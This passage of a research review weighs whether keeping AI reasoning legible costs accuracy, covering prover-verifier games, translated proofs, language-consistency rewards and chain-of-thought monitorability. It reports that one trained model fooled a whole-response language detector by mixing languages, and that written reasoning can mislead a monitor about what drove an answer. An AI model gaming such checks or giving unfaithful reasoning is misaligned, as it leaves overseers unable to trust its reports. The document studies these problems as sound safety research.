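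The study also compares only a few points on the trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible. They knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. If an earlier version had been 70% accurate and as easy to check as the helpful prover, that level of legibility would have meant giving up at most 10 percentage points of accuracy instead of 20.

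Kim and Lee's comparison of the solver with and without translation is well matched on everything that affects solving, but not on the compute used for each answer. If the translator is as large as the solver and writes about as much, the legible system needs roughly twice the compute. A developer who didn't need legible solutions could use the extra compute to let the solver work longer or check its answer. At equal compute, the loss in accuracy could therefore be more than 0.1 points. By Leike's measure of extra running compute, the tax would be about 100% even though accuracy barely changed.

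### Was the reproduced game a weak baseline?

The 22.3% for the reproduced game makes separation look like a large improvement. The original game kept about half of the gain from correctness training, however, while the reproduction kept only about a quarter. An appendix to Kim and Lee's study lists several differences between the two:

- The reproduction gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and also rescaled the verifier's scores, because training was otherwise too slow.
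- It used a different reinforcement learning method, RLOO instead of PPO, and different prompts.
- It trained the verifier to classify single solutions instead of comparing pairs. This probably mattered little, since Kirchner and colleagues found the two approaches interchangeable in early experiments.
- It started from a much weaker model, which solved about one problem in ten, compared with about four in ten for the original prover.

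The weak starting model can't fully explain the accuracy loss, because correctness training raised the solver's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%. Starting with a weak model may still have made the game harder, since a prover that is seldom right produces few correct solutions to reward.

Kim and Lee stopped the reproduced game in its fourth round because the sneaky prover had not matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the training data. The translator had eight rounds. Stopping in the fourth wasn't necessarily too early, since the original game was also meant to end when the sneaky prover could no longer succeed. But the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall, as it had in the original study, so a long final round could have lowered the reported accuracy, depending on which version of the prover they tested.

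If the reproduction had kept half of the solver's gain, as the original did, its accuracy would have been 33.3%, still 23.6 points below the solver with translator. The weak reproduction probably exaggerates the benefit of separation, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. This estimate assumes that the two base models would keep a similar share of the gain, which nobody has tested.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the new system has a separate solver and a second pass. A useful control would let a single model write private working before its proof and train it on the proof alone. If that model matched the solver's accuracy, developers could avoid the loss without a separate translator.

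The amount of accuracy lost could also depend on the kind of game. In the original game, the prover sends one solution and the verifier scores it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the game to several provers, verifiers and rounds of messages, and tests it on checking computer code. Kirchner and colleagues expect that letting the verifier and prover exchange several messages would greatly reduce the number of training examples needed.

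### What a clear proof can leave out

The main objection to separation is that a checkable proof may not show how the model found its answer. Suppose a solver remembers an answer from its training data, and a translator then writes a valid proof of it. The proof still shows that the answer is right, but someone who relies on it to judge whether the solver will succeed on a new problem could be badly misled.

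The objection is stronger outside mathematics, where an argument seldom proves its conclusion. A model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode, while a translator justifies the refusal by citing the applicant's income. The explanation could be clear and every fact in it true, but a regulator looking for discrimination would learn the wrong reason. Some decisions are also hard to justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face.

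Even in mathematics, a translator can change the argument. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with finished proofs. A language model divides a proof into small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The same model then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. Another step combines the reported errors into a verdict.

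In one olympiad proof, an early result was that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker found the mistake because the module had to state exactly what it relied on.

A translation that corrected this step would have hidden the error, and the checker would have approved a proof the solver never wrote. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that translations can be unfaithful. To reduce the risk, they can have a model compare each translation with the original and repair any differences.

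Unlike Kim and Lee, they measured whether translation made errors easier to find, although the reader was a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, not a person. They compared translation with asking the same model to check the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but translation led to fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, translation found significantly more of the errors.

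This approach doesn't reduce the solver's accuracy, because the solver has finished before the translation begins, but checking takes more work. One attempt at checking a proof with 20 modules takes 22 model calls: one for the translation, 20 for the modules and one for the verdict. Checking the original proof directly takes one call, though it is longer than each module call. In the tests, both methods were repeated up to eight times, and a step was rejected if any attempt found an error in it.

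### When the proof is part of the task

Both studies of the game grade a solution by its final answer, so an unreadable solution can get full marks. If the task is to prove a theorem, the user wants the argument, and an invalid argument is a failure even if its conclusion is correct. In that case, training for checkable solutions could improve the measured capability.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* takes this approach. Models trained only on final answers still often write invalid proofs, so its developers train a verifier to find problems without a reference solution, and use its judgements to help train the model that writes the proofs. They can also spend more compute on verification to label new proofs that are hard to check, then use these to improve the verifier. A model trained only on final answers would be a poor baseline for this task, because its training leaves out most of what the test measures.

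This method needs a good verifier, and a model that solves problems well may still be poor at checking solutions. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading olympiad proofs.

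## Does keeping a model's reasoning readable make it less accurate?

Someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer has to read its original reasoning, not a version written up afterwards. A rule that makes the reasoning readable therefore has to apply while the model is solving the problem. The simplest such rule is that the model should reason in one language, usually the language of the question.

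A program can easily check this rule, which makes it convenient to study. But the rule is only a proxy for legibility, because a chain of thought written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek-R1 is an openly available reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct answers and a fixed format. According to the company's own account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the developers therefore added a reward for consistent language:

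language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If English is the target language, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns a reward of 0.9. The training program adds this to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns as much as a correct one reasoned entirely in Chinese.

DeepSeek tested the effect by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, while language consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left performance about the same on mathematics and made it slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek shows the coding loss on a graph and calls it "slight", but doesn't give a number. The test is also indirect evidence about R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

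*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the account published in *Nature*, gives scores for the full-size model at several stages of development. To train R1, the developers started again from the same base model they had used for R1-Zero. They first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with the language reward.

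| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US school competition) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1, the readable model, ended 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 15.9 points ahead on coding. Neither difference isolates the effect of readability, because the two models had different training data and different amounts of training. R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of chip time and R1 about 41,000, plus 5,000 to produce its examples. Guo and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the second column to the small number of examples.

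### Why the same rule hurt on one test and helped on another

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on a finished model, QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Chinese developer Qwen. The test used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in Chinese and English. The model mixed languages in 77% of its answers to the Chinese problems and 0.6% of its answers to the English ones. Only about 4% of the tokens in its answers to the Chinese problems were in a language other than Chinese.

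A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program normally picks one with a high score. To stop the model from mixing languages, Li and colleagues removed the English tokens from the list, so the program had to pick the highest-scoring Chinese one. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0017).

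On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think this is because the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems, which probably appear mostly in Chinese in its training text. As evidence, they report that the unrestricted model did better on the Gaokao problems when they were given in Chinese than in English, whereas its accuracy on MATH500 was about the same in both languages. The unrestricted model still switched to English on the Gaokao problems, even though the switching lowered its accuracy there and helped only on MATH500.

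The unrestricted model was a weak baseline on the Gaokao problems, because it could have stayed in Chinese but didn't. Li and colleagues built a better one by training a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether switching language would help or harm, then using it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao problems. Two-thirds of the network's interventions on the Gaokao problems favoured English, so always reasoning in Chinese was not the best policy there either.

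Against that baseline, the loss on MATH500 would be about 7 points instead of 5.6. This estimate is rough because the 1.6-point figure is an average over subsets of the problems. The mixed-language system also received extra tuning that the Chinese-only system did not.

The restriction was probably stricter than most readers need. The most common switches were short phrases, such as the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is precise and takes one token, while the two Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous and take two tokens each. A Chinese mathematician would probably understand the English word immediately. The model also used English for stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and sometimes switched to English completely when it was stuck. A reader who knew some technical English would probably have trouble following only the complete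 switches. A rule that allowed technical terms might therefore keep the reasoning readable with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the experiment did not test such a rule.

### Asking, forcing and training

Developers can ask for a reasoning language in the prompt, force it while the model writes, or train the model to use it. Asking often fails. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 370 mathematics and science questions in each of 11 languages. When a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was asked to reason in French on competition problems written in French, it reasoned in English 97% of the time. When asked to reason in Japanese on the Japanese versions, it mostly used Chinese.

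They then began the model's reasoning for it with a sentence in the requested language, saying that it would think in that language, and let the model continue. This worked much better, but accuracy usually fell.

| Model and test | Requested language used: asked | Requested language used: opening supplied | Accuracy: asked | Accuracy: opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-derived 32B, competition mathematics | 46% | 98% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
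| R1-derived 32B, graduate science | 42% | 97% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-derived 32B, school mathematics | 94% | 99% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, competition mathematics | 33% | 96% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, school mathematics | 83% | 99% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

A study that tested the first model only on school mathematics would have found a small gain, but the model already followed the instruction on 94% of those questions, so the supplied opening could change few answers. On competition mathematics, the opening changed the language of only about half the answers, while the 8.5-point loss is an average over all of them. If the loss occurred entirely in the answers whose language changed, their accuracy fell by about 16 points.

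In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) blocked whole writing systems throughout the reasoning of three R1-derived models. The models solved logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. Restricting the models to the puzzle's own script left accuracy about the same for English, French and Chinese, but gave the lowest accuracy of any setting for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Forcing the models to use Latin letters on the Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, but produced reasoning that many Hindi readers could not follow.

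The French result doesn't show that models can reason in French without losing accuracy. French and English share an alphabet, so a model restricted to Latin letters can still answer a French question by reasoning in English. When unrestricted, the models mixed languages heavily on French puzzles.

Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the requested language almost always for Thai and Telugu, and about 80% of the time for Japanese. Its accuracy fell on all the tests, and training on 250 examples instead of 100 recovered little of the loss.

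### Does forcing a model overstate the long-run cost?

A model that learned to solve problems by mixing languages has not practiced solving them in one language. Suddenly blocking the mixing may therefore lower accuracy more than training the model to use one language from the start. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their hard restriction may itself lower accuracy.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this argument. It compares several methods on hard mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, using 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The table shows averages across the five languages. A step is one line of reasoning, and the last column counts an answer only if it is correct and at least 90% of its steps are in the question's language.

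| Method | Accuracy | Steps in the question's language | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 24.0% | 7% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 25.1% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Opening word supplied | 24.8% | 95% | 22.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 40.0% | 7% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a simple language reward | 31.8% | 98% | 30.2% |
| Gradual language training | 38.3% | 98% | 37.1% |

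Supplying the opening word seems not to reduce accuracy here, unlike in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. This is possibly because all the models had the same length limit, which may have cut off the ordinary model's reasoning and made it a weak baseline. On an easier set of mathematics questions, supplying the word lowered average accuracy from 45.5% to 37.4%.

The best-matched comparison is between reinforcement learning with and without the simple language reward, a bonus of 0.1 for answering in the right language. Both runs started from the same model, and the bonus was the only intended difference. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, so training a model under the language rule does not automatically remove the loss of accuracy.

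When Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the rule gradually, the loss fell to 1.8 points. They first showed the model English solutions with 30% of the steps translated, then used reinforcement learning with a language target that started at 10% of steps. Every 40 training updates, the program raised the target by 10 percentage points, up to 95%, if at least 90% of the correct, properly formatted answers had met it. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 1.1 if it met the target, while a wrong answer earned at most 0.1. A wrong answer that met the target therefore always earned less than a correct answer that missed it, which DeepSeek-R1's reward did not guarantee.

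The gradual method also started from different examples, so its schedule may not explain the whole improvement. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the schedule and rewarded every increase in consistency immediately, accuracy was lower than with the schedule throughout training and only slightly higher than with the simple reward.

The English scores also suggest that the simple reward disrupted training. On the English problems, the model trained only for correct answers scored 46.1%, the one with the simple reward scored 39.8%, and the gradually trained one scored 45.0%. Models like these already tend to reason in English, so the rule should have required little change there. The difficulty of reasoning in an unfamiliar language therefore can't easily explain the 6.3-point loss, though chance differences between training runs could account for part of it.

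These results support the view that suddenly forcing a model to reason in a particular language lowers accuracy more than the rule eventually would, at least for models of this size, but they don't show that the loss would reach zero. On the easier questions, the simple reward lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and the gradual method by 2.3, so the gradual method helped less there. More training text in languages such as Thai might reduce the loss further. For people who ask questions in English, the rule may already have almost no effect on accuracy, since QwQ-32B-Preview rarely mixed languages on English problems.

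### When mixed text passes the language check

M-Thinker, a method that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared with their own, seemed to reduce accuracy even less. Its average accuracy was 38.8%, only 1.2 points below that of training for correct answers alone. M-Thinker combines a language reward with a second reward, from a stronger model, for reasoning that matches good English reasoning. The language reward comes from a detector that classifies the response as a whole.

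The model learned to satisfy both rewards while still mixing languages. For example, its supposedly Thai reasoning contained Chinese and English words, but enough Thai for the detector to label the whole text as Thai. The next table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and met a required level of consistency.

| Share of steps required in the question's language | M-Thinker | Gradual training | Simple language reward |
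|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38.2% | 37.9% | 31.6% |
| 95% | 22.9% | 34.3% | 27.2% |

M-Thinker is slightly ahead under the loose requirement but last under the strict one. Its loss of accuracy is therefore small partly because it did not follow the strict requirement, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

The simple language reward also judged each response as a whole, and it mostly worked. This coarse detection seems to have become a problem only when another reward encouraged the model to keep using English and Chinese. Wang, Liu and colleagues had to reproduce M-Thinker themselves, so its designers might have got better results. Wang, Liu and colleagues' own measure can also be fooled, though less easily. It assigns one language to each line, so it could miss a few foreign words within a line.

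### When more informative reasoning comes free

Reasoning in the right language can still leave out what influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied this problem. Its main test adds a hint to a question and asks another language model, the monitor, to judge from the chain of thought whether the hint affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly clears, so catching 80% and clearing 70% gives a score of 0.56.

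Earlier studies had found that this kind of score often rises early in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the model isn't rewarded for it. That would make informative reasoning a by-product of capability training. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of task and found that the gain depends on the training data.

| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
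|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following tasks, which ask a model to satisfy explicit requirements, produced the largest early gain. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on these tasks lost substantial performance on the capability tests. The narrow range of training tasks explains this loss better than the informative reasoning does, because the same model trained on all kinds of task reached a monitoring score of 0.50, while the instruction-only version peaked at 0.39. Xiong and colleagues describe instruction-only training as the exception to a general rise in capability. A developer could therefore probably have had both better performance and more informative reasoning by using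 the broader mix.

The experiments with reasoning length give better evidence of a trade-off. Doubling the maximum length during mathematics training, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitoring score from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems instead of easy ones lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.21, but it also led to much lower performance, probably because the model found too few correct answers to learn from. Capability and informative reasoning can therefore rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on what the developer changes.

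A higher score may also exaggerate how much the reasoning reveals. When producing an answer, the higher-scoring models tended to attend more to the question and less to the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a model could reliably mention the hint even though its written reasoning had little effect on the answer.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Readable text may also differ from the computation that produces it. Wang, Lange and colleagues converted the activity in each layer of a model into the token it most resembled. When the model worked on puzzles in Hindi, those tokens were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. If the model does much of its work in another form, making it write each step in words might slow it down or lose useful information.

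In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried replacing a language model's written reasoning with its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces at each step. Normally the program uses the hidden state to choose one token, which becomes the model's next input. In their method, the model receives the hidden state itself, so it does not have to reduce its intermediate result to a single token. They first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced more of the written steps with hidden states at each stage.

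In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, written reasoning was more accurate than hidden-state reasoning on school mathematics, but less accurate on logic problems that required a search through many possible paths. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about current systems.

A fair comparison would need to match the compute used both to run the models and to train them. Each hidden step takes about as much compute as writing one token, so a system that uses 10 hidden steps could make several attempts with the compute another system uses to write 100 tokens. But the hidden-state system is slower to train, because its hidden steps have to be computed one after another, while a chip can process all the tokens of a known written solution at once. Training both systems on the same number of examples would not use the same amount of compute.

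The comparison should also include a model that answers without any intermediate steps. If it is just as accurate, neither the hidden nor the written steps are helping on those problems.
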